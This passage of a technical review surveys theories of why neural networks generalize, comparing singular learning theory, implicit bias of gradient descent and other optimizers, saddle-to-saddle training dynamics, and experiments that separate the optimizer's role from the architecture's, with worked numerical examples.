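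For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with α = 0.4 and a cut-off after the hundredth singular value, the number of examples must be much larger than a multiple of 1/s₁₀₀² so that the learner detects the first hundred singular values. It must also be much smaller than the same multiple of 1/s₁₀₁² so that the rest look like zero. These two limits differ by only 0.8 per cent. If the singular values had instead dropped from 1 to 0.001 after the hundredth, the limits would differ by a factor of a million. The tail is also not negligible, since the last 900 singular values contain 47 per cent of the total squared size of the matrix.

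We can also use Aoyagi and Watanabe's 2005 formula to check how much the cut-off affects λ for a hidden layer of width 1,000.

| Singular values treated as nonzero | λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 375,000 |
| 100 | 398,750 |
| 500 | 468,750 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 |

The last row gives the correct limit, which is the same as for a regular model. The data give no reason to choose any of the other rows, but all of them are within 25 per cent of the correct limit. Vaintrob makes the stronger claim that the singular prediction is wrong even about the power law of the free energy, but does not include the calculation. The example supports the objection that no clean cut-off exists, but does not by itself show that the predicted error is badly wrong.

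Nobody seems to have replied directly to Vaintrob's examples. In earlier discussions, Murfet answered similar doubts by saying that experiments must decide whether the asymptotic formulas hold at a given n, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at low n in small models. In a 2026 paper, Watanabe disputes the idea that singularities stop mattering in wide networks, but the paper's theorem assumes many more examples than hidden units, which is the assumption Vaintrob questions.

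### Width first or data first

Both sides study the same quantity, the prior probability V(ε) that a network of width H has an excess loss of at most ε. If we fix the width and let ε go to zero, as singular learning theory does, then

−log V(ε) ≈ λ log(1/ε).

If we fix ε and let the width grow under mean-field scaling, then

−log V(ε) ≈ H · s(ε).

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) calls s(ε) the reduced entropy. It measures how much prior probability is lost per hidden unit in reaching the required accuracy.

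The order matters even in a regular model. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features with eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the true function is zero. The model's learning coefficient is 500. By the rule for frozen features above, feature i counts as n/(n + i²) of a weight. Adding up these fractions gives the expected error, which the table compares with the two limits.

| Examples | Error with 1,000 features | Error with infinitely many features | λ/n |
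|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0078 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00039 | 0.00079 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0000050 | 0.000079 | 0.0000050 |

With 10,000 examples, the infinite-width result is nearly right and λ/n is about seven times too high, even though there are ten times as many examples as weights. With 100 million examples, λ/n is right and the infinite-width result is about 16 times too high. The switch from one to the other happens around a million examples, where n equals the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue. The earlier experiments on addition modulo 53 are well on the width-first side of this switch.

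When width is taken to infinity first, the scaling determines which theory applies, because standard scaling leads to a fixed kernel while mean-field scaling leads to learned features. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that with mean-field scaling, an infinitely wide Bayesian network can learn a target from polynomially many examples if and only if some network of polynomial width can compute it accurately. "Polynomial" here means bounded by a fixed power of the number of inputs.

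The proof converts between wide and narrow networks. It widens a network by replacing each unit with many slightly noisy copies, and narrows one by keeping a random sample of its units. Sampling works because the output is an average. For instance, sampling 10,000 units whose contributions lie between −1 and 1 changes the average by about 0.01. Sampling is harder to justify when the data have shaped the distribution of the units, so the proof redraws from the prior the parts of each unit that the data barely affect.

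Parity shows how large the difference between the scalings can be. A rotation-invariant kernel needs exponentially many examples to learn it. Parity depends only on the sum of the inputs, so a small network can compute it, and the mean-field learner needs only polynomially many examples.

The theorem assumes fully connected networks, binary inputs, bounded activations and exact Bayesian learning, so it does not show that gradient descent can learn parity. In *generalization and infinite width* (2026), Vaintrob adds that the bounds grow so quickly with depth that they are useful only for networks of two or three layers. The theorem also leaves out polynomial factors, so it doesn't show whether a network needs ten thousand examples or ten million.

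## What gradient descent selects among solutions that fit

Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem is about a Bayesian learner, which averages over all the weight settings that fit the data, whereas gradient descent ends at only one. Implicit bias, the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm and its initialization, determines which setting gradient descent reaches.

### Least norm, maximum margin and low rank

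In linear regression, gradient descent from zero ends at the least-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, because each step moves the weights only along the training inputs. For example, if the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the answer 2, the weights must satisfy β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Gradient descent from zero moves along (1, 2) and stops at (0.4, 0.8).

In classification, the usual losses have no minimum once a linear rule separates the two classes, because scaling up the rule's weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction settles. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction maximizes the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. The result holds for any starting weights, although their influence fades slowly because the weights grow only as the logarithm of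 training time.

The margin that training maximizes depends on the algorithm. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* that for coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, the margin is measured relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the only example is (1, 2) and its label is positive, gradient descent settles on the direction (1, 2), while coordinate descent settles on (0, 1) if it always changes the weight with the steepest slope. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines the same question for Muon, a newer optimizer.

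In matrix factorization, a model learns a matrix as a product of other matrices, using a few measurements of it. Gradient descent from small weights tends to find a low-rank matrix. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) describes a proved case. If the measurement matrices commute and every factor starts as the same tiny multiple of the identity, training finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) among those that fit the measurements. Minimizing this sum tends to make many singular values zero, which lowers the rank.

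But a small norm cannot be the whole explanation. Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen showed this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020), using a 2 × 2 matrix with 1s in the two off-diagonal entries, a 0 in the bottom right, and the top-left entry missing. The nuclear norm is smallest if the missing entry is 0. Under their conditions, however, the determinant keeps its sign during training. If it starts positive, the product of the two diagonal entries must stay above the product of the other two, which approaches 1. When the bottom-right entry reaches 0.01, the top-left entry is therefore at least about 100, and it grows without limit as the loss goes to zero. Every norm of the matrix grows with it, so gradient descent is not minimizing any of them. The matrix gets closer to rank 1, so rank describes the outcome better.

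### Large and small starting weights

In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient of a linear model is a difference of two squares, β = u² − v². Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly which solution gradient flow reaches when all the weights start at the same value α. Every coefficient then starts at zero. During training u and v grow or shrink exponentially, at a rate proportional to the input they multiply, and the final coefficients are

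βᵢ = α²(e^(νxᵢ) − e^(−νxᵢ)),

where ν is the one number that makes the model fit the example. For β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, the ratio β₂/β₁ is e^ν + e^(−ν). With large starting weights, a tiny ν is enough to fit the example, and the ratio is 2, as in ordinary linear regression. With small ones, ν has to be large and β₂ far outgrows β₁.

| Starting weights α | β₁ | β₂ | Growth of the tangent kernel at the training input |
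|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | × 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | × 1.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.253 | 0.873 | × 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | × 39 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | × 3,990 |

The top row shows lazy training, which finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, (0.4, 0.8). As α shrinks, the kernel changes more and the solution approaches (0, 1), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. At intermediate values of α, training minimizes a function that changes smoothly from the first measure of size to the second as α shrinks.

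The size of the starting weights can greatly affect how many examples gradient descent needs to learn a target. Woodworth and colleagues consider a target with d coefficients, of which only r are nonzero, and random Gaussian inputs. The number of examples needed is proportional to r log d with small starting weights and to d with large ones. With 10 nonzero coefficients out of 10,000, and ignoring constants, that is about 90 examples compared with 10,000. Small starting weights lose this advantage if most of the coefficients are nonzero.

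The α required can be very small. In the example above, α has to be about 0.1 to bring β₁ down to 0.1. If the input were (1, 1.1) and the equation β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 1.1, α would have to be about 0.000005, because the two coefficients grow at nearly the same rate. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is one reason experiments on matrix factorization have had trouble reaching the small-weight limit.

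The learning coefficient doesn't distinguish these solutions. For the single example, the excess loss is proportional to

K = (u₁² − v₁² + 2u₂² − 2v₂² − 2)².

The expression in brackets has a nonzero slope unless all four weights are zero, which is not a solution. So near every solution the loss is a parabola in one direction and flat in the other three, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. More data would not help much, because even if the inputs varied enough to determine both coefficients, λ would be 1 whether the true values were (0.4, 0.8) or (0, 1), and only the multiplicity m would differ.

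A prior that keeps the weights small can also make a Bayesian learner favour (0, 1), since a coefficient β needs squared weights that add up to at least |β|. But this preference is in the bounded part of the free energy, which λ does not capture. A broad prior does not reproduce the other end of the table, because it spreads the posterior over many solutions instead of concentrating it at (0.4, 0.8).

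### The same equation in other architectures

Small starting weights do not always lead to sparse coefficients. Yun and colleagues proved that a deep fully connected linear network with vanishingly small starting weights finds the least-norm solution, the same one the diagonal network finds with large starting weights. Their theory also covers linear convolutional networks, so we can give the same equation to all three networks.

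| Linear network, very small starting weights | What training minimizes | Solution of β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | sum of squared coefficients | (0.40, 0.80) |
| Diagonal, two layers | sum of absolute coefficients | (0, 1) |
| Convolutional, two layers | sum of absolute Fourier coefficients | (0.67, 0.67) |

Fourier coefficients measure how much of each frequency a pattern contains. With two inputs there are only two frequencies, whose coefficients are the sum β₁ + β₂ and the difference β₁ − β₂. In the convolutional network's solution, the difference is zero. All three networks can express every linear function, so their solutions differ because of the parameter–function map and the optimizer together.

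Gunasekar and colleagues had earlier found this preference in classification. For a fully connected linear network of any depth, gradient descent finds the ordinary maximum-margin rule. For a linear convolutional network with L layers, it favours a rule with a small sum of |Fourier coefficient|^(2/L), and so favours rules with few frequencies more strongly as depth increases. On a line of 100 pixels, for instance, a detector for one pixel contains every frequency equally. If the squared Fourier coefficients sum to 1, the absolute coefficients sum to 10 for this detector and about 1.4 for a pure wave. The two rules count as equally large in a fully connected network, but in a two-layer convolutional network gradient descent strongly favours the wave.

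The theorem assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights settle on a direction, though Yun and colleagues later removed most of the convergence assumptions. It also assumes that the filters are as wide as the input. Practical networks use smaller filters, which Gunasekar and colleagues say can change the bias. For more than two layers, the theorem shows only that the result is a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be the minimum.

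*Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) explains from the equations of training why a linear convolutional network uses only the dominant frequencies of each pattern in the data. *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024) describes a related structure in nonlinear convolutional networks, whose inner representation uses only a few frequencies.

None of this shows that convolutional networks should do better on photographs. The last layer in Gunasekar and colleagues' network is fully connected, so shifting the input can change the output. *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2023) makes the same objection to a later result on networks built for other symmetries. It argues that the result cannot explain why symmetric networks generalize better, since the networks in that result do not have the symmetry.

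### Adding one unit at a time

Small starting weights also affect the course of training. The loss often stays on a plateau for a long time, drops suddenly, and then reaches another plateau. One explanation is that training passes close to a series of saddle points, where the loss is level to first order but still falls in some direction. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give a common account for fully connected, convolutional and attention networks. It has three parts:

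1. **Narrow solutions inside wide networks.** Take the best solution of a narrow network, copy one of its hidden units, and split the unit's output weight between the original and the copy. The function is unchanged and the gradient is still zero, so the wider network can get stuck where the narrow one would have finished. These points are usually saddles.
2. **Paths that keep the network narrow.** Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. A wide network on such a path behaves like a narrower one.
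3. **Different speeds of growth.** Near a saddle, a few directions or units grow much faster than the others, which keeps training close to one of these paths until it reaches the next saddle.

In a two-layer linear network, each direction grows exponentially at a rate set by the data, namely a singular value of the correlation between inputs and answers. If the two largest singular values are 2 and 1 and the weights start at 0.001, the second direction has reached only 0.03 when the first reaches 1. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in transformers, larger units instead grow proportionally faster than smaller ones. In the simplest version, a weight grows at a rate equal to its own square, so a weight that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 when one that starts at 0.009 is still at 0.08.

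Each stage adds one or a few units. In this account, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. That means low rank for a linear network, few bends for a ReLU network, few filters for a convolutional network, and few heads for an attention network. Architectures therefore differ in which functions they learn early.

Zhang and colleagues used the theory to predict the effects of several changes, and simulations matched the predictions. Adding units shortens the plateaus in linear self-attention but hardly affects them in a fully connected linear network. Making the singular values equal removes the later plateaus in the linear network but only shortens them in the attention model. They also predicted that linear networks with large starting weights would learn in stages if those weights had low rank, and then observed those stages.

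The account is less complete for the networks people use. The first two parts hold for deep networks, but the analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't learn in stages, and two-layer tanh networks probably don't either. A linear network with a single output doesn't because one unit can already express every function the network can.

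If training stops as soon as the data fit, this process tends to leave a network that uses few units. Whether it predicts well depends on the target. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which a simple feature and several complex ones each determined the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. Such a network fails on new data in which the simple feature no longer predicts the label.

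### Training time and amount of data

Singular learning theory also describes a progression from simple to complex solutions. Once there are enough examples, the posterior jumps to a region with lower loss and a higher learning coefficient. This progression can look like the one that occurs during gradient descent, but it has a different cause.

In one simple example, the model y = ab·x₁ + cd·x₂ has true coefficients 1 and 0.1, independent inputs of variance 1 and noise of variance 1. If all the weights start at 0.001 and there is plenty of data, gradient flow on half the squared error gets halfway to the first coefficient at time 6.9 and to the second at time 58. Starting at 0.000001 roughly doubles both times, while adding more data hardly changes them. For a Bayesian learner, ignoring the second coefficient raises the expected loss by 0.005 per example, which adds up to 1 unit of free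 energy after 200 examples, regardless of starting weights or training time.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two progressions in one small network. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Each input's two weights give a point in the plane, and at the important solutions these points form regular polygons. The pentagon represents five of the inputs and has λ = 7, while the hexagon represents all six and has λ = 8.5 and a loss 30 per cent lower. The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, it switched between 600 and 700.

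They also trained the network by gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. The loss had plateaus at solutions of the same polygon family, and λ̂ rose as the loss dropped from one plateau to the next. They never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior makes that switch. The posterior can jump between distant regions, while gradient descent has to follow a path from one to the other.

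Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no necessary relation between transitions in training and Bayesian transitions. They propose the weaker hypothesis that each transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the link as still a conjecture for larger networks.

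Using λ̂ to track the stages is also problematic because the local learning coefficient is defined at local minima, while the plateaus of saddle-to-saddle training are near saddles. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the estimate was negative at the most degenerate points without further tuning, though it still ranked the points correctly.

### Flat minima

Another common explanation is the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples. As *SimBa* (2024) summarizes it, this noise keeps training out of sharp minima and guides it to flat ones, which are associated with simpler functions and better generalization.

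Flatness is a poor predictor of test error partly because rescaling a network's weights can change the flatness without changing the function. Suppose f(x) = ab·x and the correct coefficient is 1, so the loss is proportional to (ab − 1)². The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and the same test error, but the loss curves 50 times as sharply at the second. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), using the same kind of rescaling in ReLU networks. The learning coefficient λ doesn't have this problem because it is 1/2 at both settings.

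Correcting for rescaling does not make flatness a reliable predictor of generalization. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested corrected measures of sharpness on modern image and text networks. Sharpness did not correlate well with test error, and in several cases the sharper minima did better on data from a different distribution. Sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalization depending on the task. The same doubt applies to Lau and colleagues' comparison of λ̂ with test accuracy in ResNet18.

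### Deep nonlinear networks

Most of the proofs above concern linear networks or need very small starting weights. Work from 2025 and 2026 extends parts of them to deep nonlinear networks, mainly for the start of training.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved that when a deep ReLU network leaves the saddle at zero weights by the fastest route, the weight matrices of its deeper layers are close to rank 1. Those of the first few layers need not be, and the paper gives a simple dataset for which the first matrix has rank 2. The guarantee is weak at ordinary depths. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest account for at most a fraction 8x/(1 − x) of the matrix's squared size, where x = c/√ℓ and c depends on the data and the network. This limit is below 100 per cent only when ℓ is more than 81c², so if c = 1 it gives no information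 about the first 81 layers. Gradient descent might also leave by a slower route. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the rank of later saddles gradually increases, under a definition of rank suited to ReLU networks.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth activation functions. The duration depends on how many layers start small, not on the total depth. If r layers start at scale ε and the others at ordinary scale, the escape time is proportional to log(1/ε) for r = 2 and to ε^(−(r−2)) for r ≥ 3. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 5 for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. A network trained for a limited time may therefore never leave the plateau.

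Their results also limit the idea that networks learn one feature at a time. In a network with a single output, all the target's features begin to grow together at the first escape, in proportions that the target and inputs determine in advance. The theory requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs, so it does not cover targets such as the parity of two or more random bits.

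Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied training after the first escape. For networks with ReLU-like activations, they considered saddles where some hidden units have zero weights. They proved that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights remain small and their direction converges. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle where fewer units had zero weights. They used this to design a training method that starts with one unit per layer and gradually adds more. Proving that training moves from saddle to saddle until it ends is still an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

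## Experiments that separate the optimizer from the architecture

A network's learning coefficient depends on the model, the data distribution and the prior, but not on the optimizer. In the earlier model f(x) = w²(w − 1)·x, both w = 0 and w = 1 fit a true function of zero perfectly, and with enough data the Bayesian posterior concentrates near w = 0. Gradient descent with small steps ends at w = 0 if it starts below 2/3 and at w = 1 if it starts above, regardless of the amount of data. Experiments are needed to measure how much such differences matter in real networks.

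### Drawing weights at random until they fit

The most direct test is to do without an optimizer. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random until the network classified every training image correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of images, just as coin flips would match 32 two-way labels only about once in 4.3 billion tries on average.

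The random networks that fitted the training set had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even though LeNet can fit such a training set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that generalize badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites related evidence that minima reached by training with extra, wrongly labelled examples have much smaller volumes than those reached on clean data.

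Scaling up a ReLU network's weights can lower the loss without changing any classification, so Chiang and colleagues normalized the weights and compared only networks with similar normalized losses. They note that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most of the random networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the apparent tie between SGD and random networks to the starting weights. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and random networks 82.8. Such large weights give large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies the images correctly, and training stalls. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. The random networks did not improve, because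 rescaling a layer does not change their classifications. SGD also improved almost all the random networks that already fitted the data.

They then varied the width and depth of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, using up to 32 training images. Wider networks were more accurate when trained by SGD, but random networks that fit the training data had about the same accuracy at every width. Depth lowered the accuracy of the random networks, while the accuracy of SGD-trained networks either fell or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts on larger training sets.

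Guess and check is close to the Bayesian learner of singular learning theory, because it draws from a posterior that treats all fitting weights alike. The theory can explain why guess and check does not improve with width, since units beyond those the target needs can add little to λ, although 32 examples are far too few for its formulas. It does not explain why SGD improves with width. Implicit-bias theory explains that improvement better, because it predicts that the starting scale matters and that training favours large margins, and Peleg and Hein found larger margins in wider trained networks. Kernel theory also predicts an effect of scale, because a network's random starting outputs remain part of its final predictions.

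### Larger training sets

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) went beyond 32 images by using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The three convolutional networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights. A random walk flipped a few weights at a time and avoided combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. The more weight settings produce a combination, the more strongly the walk must avoid it to visit all combinations equally, so the strength of the avoidance shows how many settings produce each one. The longest run took 645 hours.

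The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network on all ten classes. The "random" column gives the most common accuracy among weight settings that fit the training set.

| Dataset | Training images | Random (%) | Full-batch gradient descent (%) | SGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
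| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's advantage generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but partly because all the accuracies are rising. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. For the other two networks, the ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST, so the evidence that the optimizer stops mattering is weaker than the percentage-point gaps suggest.

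Other experiments favour the volume hypothesis more strongly. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger training sets and found that typical networks that fit the training data often generalized as well as carefully trained ones or better, although in one example this advantage disappeared at large width. An earlier study of very small networks, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found that typical fitting networks had much higher test accuracy than trained ones.

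*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved that weights drawn at random from those that fit the training data generalize if a much smaller ReLU network can compute the target. This is because computing the target constrains only a small share of the large network's weights. Suppose a network of width w is enough, and the large network has width W and depth D. In each layer, w units reproduce the small network. Each of these units must not depend on the spare units, which fixes about W incoming weights. The weights into the spare units are free. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, only about 100,000 of the 9 million weights need particular values.

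The same count limits the learning coefficient λ. The excess loss rises at most quadratically as the fixed weights move, so λ is at most about 50,000, compared with 4.5 million for a regular model of the same size. Singular learning theory and the volume hypothesis therefore give the same explanation for why a randomly chosen network that fits the training data can generalize.

Madhow and Wang's guarantee is loose at practical sizes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong prediction is at most wdWD/n, where d is the small network's depth. For d = 3 in this example, the bound is 300,000/n. They also give a bound for when a fraction ε of the training labels is wrong. For large n it is about Wε, which is informative here only if ε is below 1 in 1,000.

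### Training without gradient noise

Another way to isolate part of the optimizer is to remove SGD's randomness. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 training images for every step. At first, they still altered the images randomly.

| Training method | Steps | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
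| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training and gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same, with a limit on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Most of the initial gap came from poor optimization. Limiting the gradient's length brought the training loss close to that of SGD, and the remaining gap was under 2 percentage points. Geiping and colleagues closed it by adding a penalty on the squared gradient of each batch. Earlier theory had shown that SGD with a sizeable learning rate behaves as if its loss included a small penalty of this kind. Suppose two batches have gradients of +1 and −1. The full gradient is zero, so ordinary full-batch training stops, but the penalty still pushes the weights towards a point where both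 batch gradients are small.

They then removed all randomness from training by replacing the random alterations with a fixed dataset ten times as large. Accuracy was 95.11 per cent, compared with 95.20 for SGD on the same images. The method also came within about half a percentage point of SGD, or beat it, on four other convolutional networks.

These results are evidence against the view that noise is essential for finding good minima. They support the more specific implicit-bias theory, which correctly predicted a penalty that could replace the noise. Kernel theory also gives noise no special role. With a fixed kernel and squared error, full-batch and small-batch training from the same starting point reach the same function if both fit the data perfectly. The architecture and its learning coefficient are the same in every row of the table, so neither can explain why accuracy ranges from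 75 to 96 per cent.

### Networks before training

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks in *Neural Redshift*. They drew random weights for fully connected networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid, and measured the complexity of the resulting picture. One measure was the average frequency in the picture's Fourier decomposition, weighted by the size of each coefficient. For example, a function with coefficients of 3 at frequency 1 and 1 at frequency 5 has complexity (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4 = 2. The other two measures were the order of the polynomials needed to describe the picture and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

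Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity, while changing the network's width had no effect on it.

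Not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. Teney and colleagues built a network with no bias toward any frequency by making its weights the coefficients of a Fourier series. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless for prediction. In ordinary networks, the complexity of the function before training correlated strongly with its complexity after training. Architectures that favour complex functions did better on some tasks that need them, such as modular arithmetic.

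Architecture-based explanations would predict these findings. Kernel theory also accounts for several of them, because the activation function, depth and weight scale determine the kernel of a very wide network, while further width hardly changes it. Singular learning theory is less useful here because its learning coefficient describes how volume shrinks very close to an optimum, whereas Teney and colleagues measured which functions fill the whole weight space.

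### An optimizer that learns all the heads together

Muon, an optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, takes the gradient for each weight matrix and makes all its nonzero singular values about 1. If the singular values are 100 and 1, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them about equally far in both.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses a simplified Muon without momentum on linear attention, where the task is to infer a linear rule from examples in the input and apply it to a new case. Gradient descent from small weights learns one head at a time, following the saddle-to-saddle pattern described in the previous section. The simplified Muon passes no saddles and learns all the heads together. The time a head takes to learn a direction of variance v is proportional to v^(−1/3), so a direction with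 one eighth of the variance takes only twice as long. The proof assumes that there are as many heads as input dimensions and that the starting weights are already aligned with the data's main directions.

Learning everything at once can hurt generalization. In one experiment, a two-layer transformer with two heads per layer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was then tested on a step of −2. When trained with SGD, it predicted this step nearly as well as a step of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did badly.

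Another experiment used a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources that shared a hidden layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 input-output pairings. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these pairings, but only the network trained with SGD gave the right answers on the other 35. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the underlying task, while the one trained with simplified Muon had a much higher effective rank.

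Muon does better than SGD on some data. When the researchers added to each MNIST image a pixel that gave away the digit's label, Muon did better if the pixel was bright. If it was faint, SGD relied on it less than Muon did, and so recognized digits better without it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* also cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-2 memorized more when trained with Muon than with SGD or Adam, another standard optimizer.

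Implicit-bias theory predicted the difference in how the heads learn, and the mechanism explains why the better optimizer depends on the data. The usual kernel regression formula assumes ordinary gradient descent, so it does not cover Muon. Switching optimizers does not change the learning coefficient. A Bayesian learner might well prefer the shared, low-rank solution in the experiment with 49 pairings, but we could not infer from that preference that Muon misses it.

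### Does SGD approximate Bayesian sampling?

If SGD chose solutions as a Bayesian sampler does, the free energy would predict where it ends up. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size approaches an optimum and then bounces around it, and that one can tune this motion to approximate the posterior. For SGD to sample more widely, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the gradient noise must have the same strength in every direction and at every point. A sampler of this kind reaches each minimum with a probability proportional to its evidence and, with enough data and equal losses, would favor the more degenerate regions. But according to research that Geiping and colleagues review, real gradient noise is uneven enough to make SGD behave quite differently around critical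 points.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Skalse and others, 2020) compares the functions that SGD finds with those drawn from a Bayesian posterior. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a fully connected network of width 1,024 about 100,000 times on 10,000 images from a two-class version of MNIST. They recorded its answers on 100 test images each time, and did the same for draws from the posterior. The same set of answers, which contained one error, made up about half the results under both methods. The average error rate was 1.88 per cent for the trained networks and 1.61 per cent for the posterior draws, and the probabilities of individual functions under the two methods were strongly correlated. The paper concludes that SGD is not the primary source of inductive bias in such networks.

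This is good evidence that the architecture accounts for most of the generalization of wide networks on simple tasks. It doesn't test the role of singularities, because the Bayesian learner was the network's infinite-width limit, which is a kernel method with fixed features. The tangent kernel had a similar average error of 1.69 per cent, but assigned probabilities below about 0.001 per cent to two functions that SGD found roughly 5 per cent of the time.

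In a later thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) found cases where the match does not hold. The overall scores of a trained two-layer convolutional network and its Bayesian counterpart on CIFAR-10 differed by only 1.4 percentage points. But the Bayesian counterpart misclassified two of the test images about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the trained network. Mingard attributes such differences to feature learning.

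Training can also beat random sampling without learning better features. For a five-layer tanh network with very large starting weights, single draws from the posterior had an error rate of 41 per cent on MNIST, while trained networks had an error rate of 9.8 per cent. The average of the posterior draws would have had an error rate of about 10 per cent. Training had produced something close to this average, as kernel theory would predict. The guess-and-check experiments also compare trained networks with single draws, so some of SGD's advantage in them may come from averaging out noise.

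### Measuring the solution that training finds

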